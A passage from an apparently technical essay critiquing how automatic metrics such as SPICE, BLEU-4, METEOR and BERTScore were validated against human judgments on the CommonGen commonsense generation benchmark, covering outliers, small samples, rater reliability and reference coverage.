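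SPICE's one advantage is that it never ranks below second. That is a reason to prefer it to BLEU-4, whose result depends heavily on how one counts, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that SPICE agrees with people best.

### Coverage on both sides

Multiplying by coverage makes sense if the aim is to rank systems, because the task is to use all the given words, and a system should not get full credit for sensible sentences that leave out the awkward ones. GPT-2 left out about a fifth of the given words.

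The weighting makes less sense for testing whether a metric measures plausibility. The students compared sentences for plausibility, on concept sets where coverage was probably equal. The weighting adds coverage back into the human ranking, so a metric that responds to coverage will agree with that ranking better, although the students' opinions of the sentences have not changed.

Using coverage itself as the metric shows how large this effect is. Weighting raises coverage's correlation with the first-place ranking from 0.43 to 0.60, the same as BLEU-4. METEOR and ROUGE-2 gain just as much, going from 0.77 to 0.94, as expected, since they rank the five pretrained systems in exactly the order of their coverage.

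The unweighted first places are the better test of plausibility, and SPICE scores highest on them, at 0.83. But it again leads METEOR by the smallest possible margin, one swap of neighbouring systems, and those systems are again T5 and BART. If BART had won half a percentage point more first places and T5 slightly fewer, METEOR would have scored 0.83 and SPICE 0.77.

### One weak system

Every metric in the table ranks the Levenshtein variant last, as do the students, who ranked it first only 3.2% of the time. It is the only one of the six without pretraining. Ranking it last is easy, but doing so raises every metric's correlation.

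Without the Levenshtein variant, SPICE's correlation with the coverage-weighted human ranking falls from 0.89 to 0.80, CIDEr's from 0.71 to 0.50 and BLEU-4's from 0.60 to 0.30. The correlations for METEOR and ROUGE-2 fall only to 0.90. Coverage alone also reaches 0.90, because the Levenshtein variant was the only system with badly misleading coverage. Counting the given words therefore predicts the weighted human ranking of the five pretrained systems better than SPICE does.

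Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) studied this problem in machine translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* re-examined the metrics in a 2019 evaluation where people had rated translations from 0 to 100. The English-to-German task had 22 systems, including two very bad outliers. BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.97 with the outliers and 0.81 without them. For YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source instead of a reference, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all of its apparent agreement with people came from those two systems.

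Mathur and colleagues propose a rule for finding outliers that the outliers themselves cannot easily distort. For human scores *s*, it computes

*z* = (*s* − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and removes a system if *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Applied to the unweighted first-place rates on CommonGen, the rule gives the Levenshtein variant a *z* of about −4.8. On the coverage-weighted rates, where its high coverage helps it a little and the other systems are more spread out, *z* is −2.52, only just past the limit. A rule like this is rough with six systems, but it agrees with what a glance at the table suggests.

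An outlier can also lower a metric's correlation with human scores. Most metrics in the 2019 evaluation scored an outlier too highly for Gujarati to English, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation calculated without outliers. On CommonGen, both correlations are informative because the metrics give low scores to a system that writes nonsense but are less reliable at ranking systems that mostly avoid it.

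### Too few systems

Six systems are few even for this kind of research. Mathur and colleagues considered the 10 to 15 systems in a typical translation evaluation too few to determine whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve. For German to English, they computed correlations over four neighbouring systems at a time. BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, though the two groups differed by only one system.

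*Investigating Data Variance in Evaluations of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) also notes that comparing metrics on too few systems may give insignificant differences and inconclusive results. It builds 142 synthetic systems and, for about 10,000 pairs of them, counts how often each metric disagrees with people about which system is better. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) adds that human and metric averages may correlate highly by chance in one round of data collection, and that a repeat could give a different result.

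SPICE's 0.94 is still decent evidence that it ranks systems better than chance. Of the 720 possible orders of six systems, only six agree with a given order at least that well, so a metric that ranked at random would do so once in 120 attempts. But the result is almost no evidence that SPICE does better than METEOR, because that is a much finer comparison and six systems are too few to support it.

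The choice of correlation coefficient also matters. Organizers of the yearly translation evaluations switched from Spearman's correlation to Pearson's in 2014 because many systems had nearly equal scores, and Spearman's heavily penalizes a metric for putting such a pair in the wrong order. BART and T5 present the same problem. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives further reasons for the switch, including that researchers can test whether two metrics' Pearson correlations differ significantly. Lin and colleagues report no such test.

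Pearson's correlation handles near ties better but gives outliers more influence. Between CIDEr and the coverage-weighted first places, it is 0.83 with the Levenshtein variant included and 0.61 without it. SPICE reaches 0.83 without that system, a fairly clear advantage over CIDEr. Coverage alone reaches 0.93.

Mathur and colleagues also check whether a metric ranks each pair of systems in the same order as people do. The six CommonGen systems form 15 pairs. People barely separated BART from T5, or BERT-Gen, UniLM and GPT-2 from one another, which leaves 11 pairs with a larger difference. SPICE, METEOR and ROUGE-2 agree with people on all 11. CIDEr and BLEU-4 agree on ten, but score UniLM above BART. People's preference for BART over UniLM is itself uncertain, since BART's lead in first places (26.3% to 21.0%) is not much larger than the standard error, and the two tie on top-three places.

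Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 ways of correlating metrics with people. They combined Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients with four ways of grouping the scores. One was the system level, and the other three were:

- Global: pool every output from every system and compute one correlation.
- Input level: correlate the systems' scores for each input separately, then average over inputs.
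- Item level: correlate the scores within each system, then average over systems.

They applied these correlation methods to 32 metrics on six datasets covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. To measure how well each method distinguishes between two metrics, they randomly exchanged the metrics' scores many times and checked how often the difference in correlation exceeded the real one. To measure stability, they split the inputs in half at random 1,000 times and compared the rankings of metrics from the two halves. Global correlation did best on both tests, and system-level correlation did worst. Pearson's did better than Spearman's, which did better than Kendall's.

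Lin and colleagues thus chose the best metric by system-level correlation, the grouping that is worst at distinguishing metrics. Leaderboard users do care about system-level agreement, because a leaderboard compares whole systems. But the published correlations reduce the students' 1,500 comparisons to the order of six numbers, and those comparisons would have supported a much stronger test. Lin and colleagues could have counted how often each metric scored the preferred sentence higher, or computed a correlation across the six sentences for each concept set.

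### How the claim spread

Because of this result, the leaderboard ranked systems by SPICE. This put KG-BART (29.63) above EKI-BART (29.58), although EKI-BART scored higher on both BLEU-4 and CIDEr.

Later papers on new systems repeated this justification. Wang and colleagues used SPICE as their primary metric because it "correlates the most with human evaluation", citing Lin and colleagues. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieve, Caption, Generate*, cited the same finding, though they also reported BERTScore despite the footnote. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *KGR4*, wrote slightly more cautiously that Lin and colleagues "claim" SPICE is the most relevant to human evaluation, but still gave it priority. All these citations rest on results from the same six systems, so they don't show that the finding was replicated.

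The metrics Lin and colleagues chose stayed in use for years, including in *The Mystery of Compositional Generalization in Graph-based Generative Commonsense Reasoning* (2024). More recent work has begun to replace SPICE as the main measure of quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) and *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) both use a language model to compare outputs, then multiply the share of wins and ties by coverage. Their coverage measure is stricter than the earlier one because a sentence counts only if it uses all the given words.

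USC INK Lab's newer leaderboard also multiplies by a third factor, the share of examples in which every given word has the right part of speech. As with the first-place rates, the resulting ranking can differ from the order of preference. One version of GPT-4 won or tied 50.8% of the time and another 50.4%, but the first ranks lower because it scored lower on coverage and parts of speech.

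## Later tests against human ratings

In the original comparison on CommonGen, Lin and colleagues compared metrics with human judgments of six systems and published only system-level correlations. Later studies collected ratings of individual sentences, so they can test whether a metric distinguishes plausible sentences from implausible ones. How informative these tests are depends on what the researchers asked the raters and how well the raters agreed.

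### What researchers ask raters

In *SAPPHIRE*, Feng, Huynh and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of improving CommonGen systems. Their raters scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for commonsense, defined as the plausibility of the events described, and separately for fluency. *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation* (2021) asked raters to score the commonsense plausibility of replies in a conversation from 1 to 10, without giving much weight to grammar and fluency.

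Tian, Zhang and Peng (2023) gave raters much more guidance when they tested *BOOST*, a method for steering a language model towards more sensible sentences. Its main test uses CommonGen's concept sets. Raters scored from 1 to 4 how well each sentence fitted their everyday knowledge of the world. The instructions told them to ignore minor grammatical mistakes and included worked examples, in which a misspelled sentence about a dog playing with a frisbee in a park gets a 4 and "A man is holding a tree and sitting on it" gets a 1.

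In another worked example, a supermarket employee watches a customer prepare the food, so the roles are exchanged as in the swapped frisbee sentence. The instructions give this a 2 instead of a 1 because customers and employees both belong in supermarkets. The swapped frisbee sentence would probably get a 2 as well, since men, dogs and frisbees belong together. The scale therefore gives some credit for related words even when the event is wrong. A score of 2 also covers sentences that are "too general", so a vague but plausible sentence can lose points.

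Tian and colleagues also asked raters how much they liked each sentence overall, and these ratings differed from the commonsense ratings. Among ten sources of CommonGen sentences, the human references ranked first for commonsense (3.49) but seventh for overall liking (2.99). In a separate test on concept sets such as *ant*, *eat* and *telephone*, raters compared 100 pairs of sentences by ChatGPT and BOOST. They favored ChatGPT's sentence on commonsense in 53% of the pairs and BOOST's in 30%, but overall they preferred BOOST's in 47% and ChatGPT's in 28%.

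In many studies, human raters aren't asked about plausibility. Clinciu and colleagues reviewed 34 papers from 2018 to 2020 on systems that generate text using commonsense knowledge. Only four of the 70 human evaluations in these papers came with a definition of common sense, and one of those was CommonGen's. Criteria with "commonsense" in their name also appeared four times, compared with six for fluency.

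For 30 of 56 evaluation entries, the papers did not give the question raters answered, so readers cannot tell whether a high rating means a sentence made sense or read well. The reviewers also had trouble finding out how the evaluations worked. When all three coded the same ten papers, their agreement on how the researchers had collected responses was only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers many tasks, most often question answering and dialogue, so CommonGen studies may be better documented. Its results are still a reason to check what raters were asked before relying on a correlation with "human judgment".

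### How far people agree about common sense

No metric could match people's judgments if people disagreed completely about what makes sense. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people judged each statement.

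The study scores a statement by how widely people share it. Consensus is 0% when people split evenly and 100% when they are unanimous. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer. The score is the geometric mean of the two. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed, so consensus was 73%. Awareness was 95%, which gives a score of √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%. Other statements divided people more, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which only 12 of 21 agreed with.

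Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and computed every statement's score in each half. The average correlation between the halves was 0.60. The scores measure how much agreement a statement attracts, not whether people find it sensible, so this correlation is not the limit for a plausibility metric. Two groups could both accept a statement by a large majority and still give it quite different scores, especially with only 11 or 12 people per statement in each half.

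The statements also differ from CommonGen sentences. Many are aphorisms or opinions that people agree or disagree with as general claims, whereas a sentence like "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" describes a scene. People agreed more about facts than about opinions, by 9.4 points on average. They also agreed more about the physical world than about social life, and more about literal statements than about figures of speech. CommonGen sentences are nearly all literal descriptions of physical scenes, so people should agree more about them than about the average statement in this study.

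The ratings in BOOST support this expectation. Tian and colleagues had three workers rate each sentence, and the Spearman correlation between their ratings rose from 0.56 to 0.67 when the workers also had to mark the part that made no sense. Having to mark an error presumably made them read more carefully. It also discourages low ratings based on a general dislike of the sentence, since a rater has to find something to mark.

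### The ceiling for a perfect metric

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the raters' individual errors. If two raters correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over *k* raters:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With three raters and *r* = 0.67, the reliability of the averaged ratings is 2.01/2.34, or 0.86. This is the expected correlation between these averages and the averages from three new raters. A metric that measured the underlying quality perfectly would have no errors of its own, so its expected correlation with the averages is higher, at about 0.93 (the square root of the reliability).

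This is only an estimate, because the formula assumes that raters make independent errors and was designed for Pearson's correlation. The estimate also assumes that 0.67 is the typical correlation between two individual raters, which Tian and colleagues don't state explicitly. If 0.67 were instead the reliability of the averages, the ceiling would be 0.82. Without the request to mark errors, the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89. The request therefore improved reliability, but three raters would have been enough for a useful test with or without it.

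A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that the ratings measure plausibility. If all three workers gave a vague sentence a 2 because the instructions mention generality, they would agree perfectly. The ratings would then partly reflect generality, so even a perfect measure of plausibility alone could have a correlation below 0.93.

### Correlations for individual sentences

Tian and colleagues compared METEOR and BERTScore with each sentence's average commonsense rating. The last column shows each correlation divided by the ceiling (0.927 before rounding), which estimates what the correlation would be if the ratings had no random error.

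| Metric | Spearman correlation | Corrected for rater noise |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR, all references | 0.214 | 0.231 |
| BERTScore, one reference | 0.280 | 0.302 |
| BERTScore, all references | 0.302 | 0.326 |

Rater noise explains very little of the shortfall. For noise alone to reduce a perfect metric's correlation to 0.302, the averaged ratings would need a reliability of about 0.09, but theirs is 0.86. Even with the lower ceiling of 0.82, correcting for noise would raise BERTScore's correlation to only 0.37.

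With a correlation of 0.3, BERTScore with all references would agree with the averaged ratings on which of two random sentences is more plausible roughly 60% of the time, assuming that scores and ratings both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions. METEOR would agree about 57% of the time, and a coin toss 50%. A perfect metric would reach only about 88%, because the ratings contain some noise. BERTScore would therefore be a poor way to choose between two sentences, though even a weak signal can be useful over hundreds of sentences.

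BERTScore's correlation rose by only 0.022 when it used all the references, about four per sentence, instead of just the first. Tian and colleagues give no sample size for these correlations, so it isn't clear whether this gain is real. They also don't name the BERTScore variant. Their own scorer, which uses no references, did about as well as BERTScore.

The raters' agreement of 0.67 suggests that the sentences differed noticeably in plausibility. If nearly all of them had made sense, the raters would have found it harder to agree, and even a good metric would have had little variation to detect. A lack of variation is therefore a less likely reason for the low correlations.

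Lin and colleagues said they left BERTScore out of CommonGen because it correlates poorly with human judgment. These results don't fit well with that reason, because BERTScore's correlation is poor but METEOR's is lower. Lin and colleagues ranked whole systems, so both findings could be correct. For individual sentences, however, BOOST gives no reason to prefer METEOR.

### BLEU, coverage and commonsense in BOOST

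Tian and colleagues also report that, across system averages, BLEU-4 had a Pearson correlation of 0.914 with coverage but only −0.08 with commonsense ratings. They suggest that BLEU-4 and other measures of superficial overlap cannot identify sensible sentences, at least in their setting.

The figure for coverage holds up well, but the one for commonsense has a problem. The systems fall into five groups, each built on one language model used in one way:

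- GPT-2 after brief training on CommonGen
- Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, with no examples of the task
- Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of the LLaMA model, after brief training on CommonGen
- Alpaca with no examples of the task
- Alpaca with a few examples

Raters saw the sentences in each group together and were told to compare them. Tian and colleagues therefore warn that ratings from different groups are not directly comparable, but a correlation pooled over all the systems relies on comparing them.

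Systems that were rated twice show the size of the problem. A\*esque, a method that forces a model to include the given words, received 2.37 for commonsense when rated alongside other systems based on GPT-2, and 3.07 in a later comparison with systems from several groups. The difference of 0.70 is nearly twice the largest gap between any two systems in the same group. The GPT-2 group has both the highest average BLEU-4 and by far the lowest average rating. This lowers the pooled correlation, although the low ratings partly reflect which other systems the raters saw.

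Computing the correlation within each group avoids this. For the 22 published entries, BLEU-4's correlation with commonsense ratings is −0.05 for GPT-2, 0.69 for Flan-T5, and 0.68, 0.23 and 0.65 for the three uses of Alpaca, each based on only four to six systems. Subtracting each group's average before combining the groups gives 0.37, compared with 0.03 when the entries are pooled without this adjustment. With so few systems, 0.37 is still not distinguishable from zero. But the claim that BLEU-4 has almost no relation to commonsense ratings depends on pooling ratings that aren't comparable. The same adjustment leaves BLEU-4's correlation with coverage at 0.91.

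### The same model trained for different goals

BOOST's design allows a better test than any of these correlations. In every group, Tian and colleagues attached a small additional network to the same language model and trained it for three different goals:

- Lex rewards a sentence only for including all the given words.
- BOOST CS rewards it only for common sense, as an automatic scorer judges it.
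- BOOST Joint multiplies the two rewards.

The table shows BLEU-4 and the average human commonsense rating for each.

| Language model | Lex: BLEU-4 | Lex: rating | CS: BLEU-4 | CS: rating | Joint: BLEU-4 | Joint: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, brief training | 29.8 | 2.38 | 23.6 | 2.64 | 30.1 | 2.54 |
| Flan-T5, no examples | 26.0 | 3.04 | 21.6 | 3.14 | 25.6 | 3.12 |
| Alpaca, brief training | 30.5 | 3.12 | 28.9 | 3.36 | 30.3 | 3.32 |
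| Alpaca, no examples | 30.1 | 3.03 | 24.4 | 3.36 | 29.7 | 3.32 |
| Alpaca, a few examples | 30.8 | 3.26 | 28.4 | 3.38 | 30.1 | 3.36 |

In all five groups, Lex has a higher BLEU-4 than BOOST CS, but raters found its sentences less sensible. In every group except GPT-2, the BLEU-4 ranking of the three trained systems is the reverse of the raters' ranking. The positive correlations within groups come largely from the unmodified language model, which has the lowest BLEU-4 and the lowest rating in every group. Among the three trained systems alone, the combined correlation is −0.64, again after subtracting group averages.

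BOOST CS leaves out more of the given words than Lex in every group, so Lex's higher BLEU-4 score is reasonable for a leaderboard. But if coverage explains that score, BLEU-4 can rise while plausibility falls.

Comparing Lex with BOOST Joint largely controls for coverage, which differs by at most 0.6 percentage points. Raters scored BOOST Joint higher in all five groups, by 0.08 to 0.29 points, but its BLEU-4 was slightly higher in one group and slightly lower in the other four. With coverage nearly fixed, BLEU-4 therefore barely changed when plausibility improved, and it usually fell.

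Changing coverage had a much larger effect on BLEU-4. Switching from the unmodified model to Lex raised coverage by 5.5 percentage points on average and BLEU-4 by 8.4 points, but raised the commonsense rating by only 0.09. Switching from Lex to BOOST Joint raised the rating by 0.17 and lowered BLEU-4 by 0.3. In the equation for a valid metric, BLEU-4 has a large coefficient for coverage and a coefficient near zero for plausibility, at least for differences of this size.

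Tian and colleagues report that BOOST's gain over the unmodified models is statistically significant, but they report no such test against Lex. The gain over Lex is still fairly convincing because it is consistent. Raters also preferred BOOST Joint to Lex in all five groups on the second collection of concept sets, which has no references and therefore no BLEU scores. The differences in plausibility are small, at most 0.29 on a four-point scale, so BLEU-4 might still reflect a much larger one. Tian and colleagues did not report CIDEr, SPICE or BERTScore for these systems.

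### Choosing the better of two outputs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, tested more metrics on CommonGen than Tian and colleagues did. Their data consisted of 2,796 outputs from six systems and human rankings of pairs of outputs for the same concept set. For each metric, they report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs it ranked the same way people did.

| Metric | Ranking accuracy |
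|---|---|
| BLEU | 26.8% |
| CIDEr | 32.6% |
| chrF | 33.0% |
| METEOR | 33.9% |
| SEScore2 | 34.4% |
| BARTScore | 37.0% |
| PRISM | 38.0% |
| BERTScore | 38.8% |
| BLEURT | 39.5% |

The metric chrF counts matching sequences of characters, PRISM uses a translation model to estimate whether one sentence paraphrases another, and SEScore2 learns from sentences with artificial errors.

All nine metrics scored below 50%, but whether that is worse than chance depends on how Xu and colleagues counted ties, which they don't explain. They mention removing tied pairs only from the data they used to train their own metric. If they had also removed ties from the test, a random metric would score 50%, and all nine metrics would tend to score the worse sentence higher. That is hard to believe, since METEOR and BERTScore both correlated positively with the ratings in BOOST.

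A more likely explanation is that people rated some pairs as equal and Xu and colleagues kept those pairs. Most metrics almost never give two different sentences exactly the same score, so they would get nearly every tied pair wrong. If *t* is the share of tied pairs, then

random metric = (1 − *t*)/2 and perfect metric that never ties = 1 − *t*

If a third of the pairs were tied, for instance, these figures would be 33% and 67%. BERTScore would then be right on about 58% of the untied pairs, close to the 60% implied by its correlation in BOOST, and METEOR and CIDEr would be right on about half. The true share of ties is unknown, so the percentages cannot show how far any metric is above or below chance.

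The order of the metrics is more informative because they were all tested on the same pairs. The metrics based on neural networks do better than those that count n-grams, and BERTScore again does better than METEOR. The gaps between PRISM, BERTScore and BLEURT are too small to mean much. BLEU may come last partly because of ties in its own scores. Without smoothing, it gives many single sentences a score of zero, and it would get no credit on a pair of such sentences if people preferred one of them.

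Xu and colleagues found a similar order on BAGEL, a benchmark in which a system turns keywords into a line of dialogue. The Kendall correlations with human ratings of 202 outputs were 0.11 for BLEU, 0.13 for METEOR, 0.16 for CIDEr, 0.17 for BERTScore and 0.23 for BLEURT. Among these five, BLEU was again last and BLEURT first, but CIDEr and METEOR changed places. chrF did marginally worse than BLEU, and SEScore2 marginally better than BLEURT. The ratings cover qualities of the dialogue other than plausibility, so they are stronger evidence that neural metrics work better in general than that they measure plausibility better.

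It is also unclear what the CommonGen rankings measure, because Xu and colleagues don't say who made them or what question the judges answered. The rankings seem to be separate from the students' rankings in the original CommonGen study, which covered only 600 outputs. If the judges considered fluency or coverage as well as plausibility, the accuracies are weaker evidence of how well a metric identifies the sentence that makes sense.

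### Better scores and plausibility in SAPPHIRE

The SAPPHIRE study is the only one of these to report SPICE scores alongside separate ratings of plausibility. Feng, Huynh and colleagues modified the training of the base and large versions of two pretrained models, BART and T5, in three ways. Keyword augmentation and attention augmentation added words from the references to the concept sets during training. The third method, phrase-to-text, took phrases from a model's first attempt and had a second model combine them into a new sentence.

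The human evaluation covered only BART-large and T5-base. Two raters scored each system's sentences for 48 concept sets. The table gives the average plausibility and fluency ratings alongside three of the metrics, all multiplied by 100 except CIDEr.

| System | Plausibility | Fluency | SPICE | CIDEr | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 4.06 | 3.92 | 31.85 | 16.42 | 59.95 |
| with keyword augmentation | 3.92 | 4.13 | 33.15 | 17.37 | 60.83 |
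| with attention augmentation | 4.06 | 4.10 | 33.30 | 17.49 | 60.87 |
| with phrase-to-text | 4.13 | 4.17 | 33.60 | 17.50 | 61.30 |
| T5-base | 3.83 | 4.02 | 31.95 | 16.26 | 61.40 |
| with keyword augmentation | 4.04 | 4.04 | 32.75 | 17.37 | 61.88 |
| with attention augmentation | 3.98 | 4.13 | 32.85 | 17.04 | 61.28 |
| with phrase-to-text | 4.08 | 4.02 | 33.20 | 16.84 | 61.46 |

Keyword augmentation improved BART-large on every metric that Feng, Huynh and colleagues reported, but its human plausibility rating fell from 4.06 to 3.92. Attention augmentation also raised every metric for BART-large but left plausibility unchanged. The metrics matched human ratings better for T5-base, where all three methods raised both SPICE and plausibility.

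Treating the eight systems as data points gives the following Pearson correlations.

| Metric | With plausibility | With fluency |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| SPICE | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| CIDEr | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | −0.08 | 0.38 |
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.63 |

With eight systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be distinguishable from zero. No metric's correlation with plausibility is that high, so these correlations can't establish which metric is best. Still, a simple count of the given words that appear in the output correlates with plausibility as well as METEOR does, and slightly better than SPICE.

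Every metric correlates more strongly with fluency than with plausibility, and for SPICE and CIDEr the correlation with fluency is strong enough to distinguish from zero. Metrics with poor discriminant validity would produce this pattern, although eight systems are too few to show that the two columns differ. The pattern also fits what Feng, Huynh and colleagues saw in the outputs of their unmodified models, which often produced phrases instead of full sentences, such as "hands sitting on a chair", and sometimes dropped a noun. Fixing such faults makes a sentence more like the references, whether or not it makes the event more plausible.

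BERTScore's negative correlation comes mostly from a difference between the two models. It tends to score T5-base's sentences higher, while people rated BART-large's as slightly more plausible on average. Once each model's average is subtracted, BERTScore's correlation with plausibility is 0.23 and SPICE's is 0.47. So BERTScore did worse than SPICE here, even though it beat METEOR on individual sentences in the other two studies. With so few systems, the conflict may be due to chance.

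The human ratings are also imprecise. If the sentences' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the mean over 48 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.12, so the fall from 4.06 to 3.92 could easily be noise. The metric scores are much more precise because they are averaged over 360 concept sets and two training runs. For BART-large with phrase-to-text, the gain in SPICE was highly significant (p = 0.00007), but plausibility rose by only 0.07, a change too small for a study of this size to detect.

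Some of the remaining errors closely resemble the swapped frisbee sentence. Given *chase*, *ball*, *owner*, *dog* and *throw*, a smaller BART model produced "A dog is throwing a ball into a chase." With keyword augmentation, it produced "A dog is about to throw a ball to its owner." The new sentence is more fluent but still has the dog throwing the ball. The augmented model scored higher than the original on BLEU-4, METEOR, CIDEr, SPICE and BERTScore. Raters didn't evaluate the augmented model, but the example shows that a system can improve on all five metrics and still produce sentences that mix up the roles of dog and owner.

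### No sentence-level figure for SPICE

The CommonGen leaderboard used SPICE to rank systems, but there appears to be no published sentence-level correlation between SPICE and human ratings of plausibility on CommonGen. Such a correlation would be the most direct test of whether SPICE gives sensible sentences higher scores. Tian and colleagues tested only METEOR and BERTScore at that level, and Xu and colleagues left SPICE out of their comparison.

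The nearest evidence comes from image captions. Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on Flickr 8K and on a second collection of captions with human scores. On the second collection, its Kendall correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.36 for CIDEr, 0.35 for METEOR and 0.18 for BLEU-4. They describe SPICE's advantage on individual captions as modest. If that advantage carried over to CommonGen, SPICE would do slightly better than METEOR on single sentences, but METEOR's correlation in BOOST was only 0.214.

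The missing figure would not be hard to compute, since Xu and colleagues released their data and SPICE needs only the outputs and their references. Anyone computing it would have to state how they treated ties, which are common in SPICE scores.

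## What references leave out and what high scores reward

A metric that uses references can give full credit only to scenes that the reference writers thought of. CommonGen has about five references per concept set, and many sets fit more scenes than that. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* states that the references do not adequately cover all the sensible sentences. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) stopped comparing outputs with references because its version of the task requires the given words in a particular order, and the references don't include every order.

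### Why similarity levels off

Lin and colleagues settled on about five references because the typical similarity among them had stopped changing by then. Average similarity levels off whether or not the references cover every scene. Suppose that each writer independently picks scene *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Then

chance that two writers pick the same scene = Σ *p*ᵢ²

chance that a new writer picks a scene missing from five references = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)⁵

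The chance that two writers agree doesn't depend on the number of references, so the expected average agreement is the same for two references as for fifty. Collecting more only makes the estimate less variable. The invented cases below show how little we can learn from this average about how well the references cover the scenes. The last column is for a program that always describes the most common scene.

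| Scenes that writers pick | Two writers agree | New writer's scene is missing | Program agrees with a writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenes, 50% each | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| One scene 70%, thirty others 1% each | 49% | 29% | 70% |
| Ten scenes, 10% each | 10% | 59% | 10% |

Writers agree about half the time in both of the first two cases. But five references cover almost everything people would write when there are two scenes, and miss more than a quarter of it when there is one favourite and thirty rarer ones. Real similarity is a matter of degree, so the numbers would be less clear-cut, but the average could still be stable when many scenes are missing from the references.

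### The human "upper bound"

USC INK Lab's archived leaderboard lists the scores of human sentences against one another as an "upper bound": 46.49 for BLEU-4, 37.64 for CIDEr and 52.43 for SPICE. These scores measure how much the writers agree, so a system can score lower even if its sentences make just as much sense. If five people described five different but sensible scenes, their sentences would all score badly.

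A perfect SPICE score is nearly impossible once the references differ. A word-for-word copy of the frisbee reference scores 1 against that reference alone. If the reworded sentence is added as a second reference, SPICE merges the two graphs into one with nine tuples. The copy has only six of them, so its score falls to 2 × 6/(6 + 9), or 0.80, although the sentence is just as sensible as before.

The human score isn't really an upper bound either, because a program can outscore people by choosing the most common scene more often than they do. In the cases above, a program that always picks that scene agrees with a writer at least as often as another writer does. This is true for any set of probabilities, because Σ *p*ᵢ² can't be larger than the largest *p*ᵢ.

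This happens with real systems. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) scored each reference against the others for the same input and averaged the results. They also scored a system against the same numbers of references. The table lists the human score first and the system's second.

| Task | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
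| COCO photographs | 19.5 / 30.3 | 24.2 / 25.1 | 0.88 / 1.05 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| VATEX videos, in English | 24.1 / 30.6 | 24.9 / 23.0 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 38.2 / 41.8 | 33.1 / 32.6 | 2.20 / 2.13 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The system scores higher than people on BLEU in every task Caglayan and colleagues tested, and on photographs it scores higher on all four metrics they used. The video system was only a baseline they trained themselves, so it is unlikely to have described the videos better than people did. They advise against using such comparisons to claim that a system has reached human level. They did not test SPICE or CommonGen.

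Collecting more references would help with missing scenes, but it can also make vague sentences score better. Caglayan and colleagues searched a set of training captions for the one sentence that would get the highest BLEU if it were used as the caption for every test video. For a dataset with up to 41 references per video, that sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for the best system at the time. It did much worse on CIDEr, scoring 0.15 against the system's 0.78.

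### From T5-Large to DKMR²

The archived leaderboard covers June 2020 to June 2022. The table shows some of its entries, all scored with five references per concept set.

| System | Date | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | June 2020 | 31.96 | 15.13 | 28.86 |
| EKI-BART | October 2020 | 35.95 | 17.00 | 29.58 |
| RE-T5 | January 2021 | 40.86 | 17.66 | 31.08 |
| KGR4 | May 2021 | 42.82 | 18.42 | 33.56 |
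| KFCNet | June 2021 | 43.62 | 18.85 | 33.91 |
| RACo | May 2022 | 43.12 | 19.14 | 34.03 |
| DKMR² | June 2022 | 44.33 | 19.54 | 34.59 |
| People | | 46.49 | 37.64 | 52.43 |

DKMR² closed 85% of the gap between T5-Large and people on BLEU-4, but only 24% on SPICE and 20% on CIDEr. If these gaps measured how much common sense the systems still lacked, the three figures should be roughly similar.

The SPICE gain of 5.7 points is also small compared with the effect of training choices. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller T5-base model, it scored 30.8 on the original test references, whereas the leaderboard's version had scored 22.0. They note that other researchers found a similar gap. Part of the gap probably arose because the leaderboard's version left out nearly a quarter of the given words.

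### Retrieving captions

EKI-BART, RE-T5, KGR4, KFCNet and DKMR² search a large collection of existing sentences for ones that contain some of the words in the concept set. They pass the best matches and the concept set to a pretrained model that generates the final sentence.

Fan, Gong and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach to CommonGen with EKI-BART, in *An Enhanced Knowledge Injection Model for Commonsense Generation*. They compared retrieval from Wikipedia with retrieval from a collection that combined video captions, CommonGen's own training sentences and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on photo captions. They also submitted the retrieved sentences unchanged as answers. The table shows the SPICE scores on the original test references, where BART without retrieval scored 30.1.

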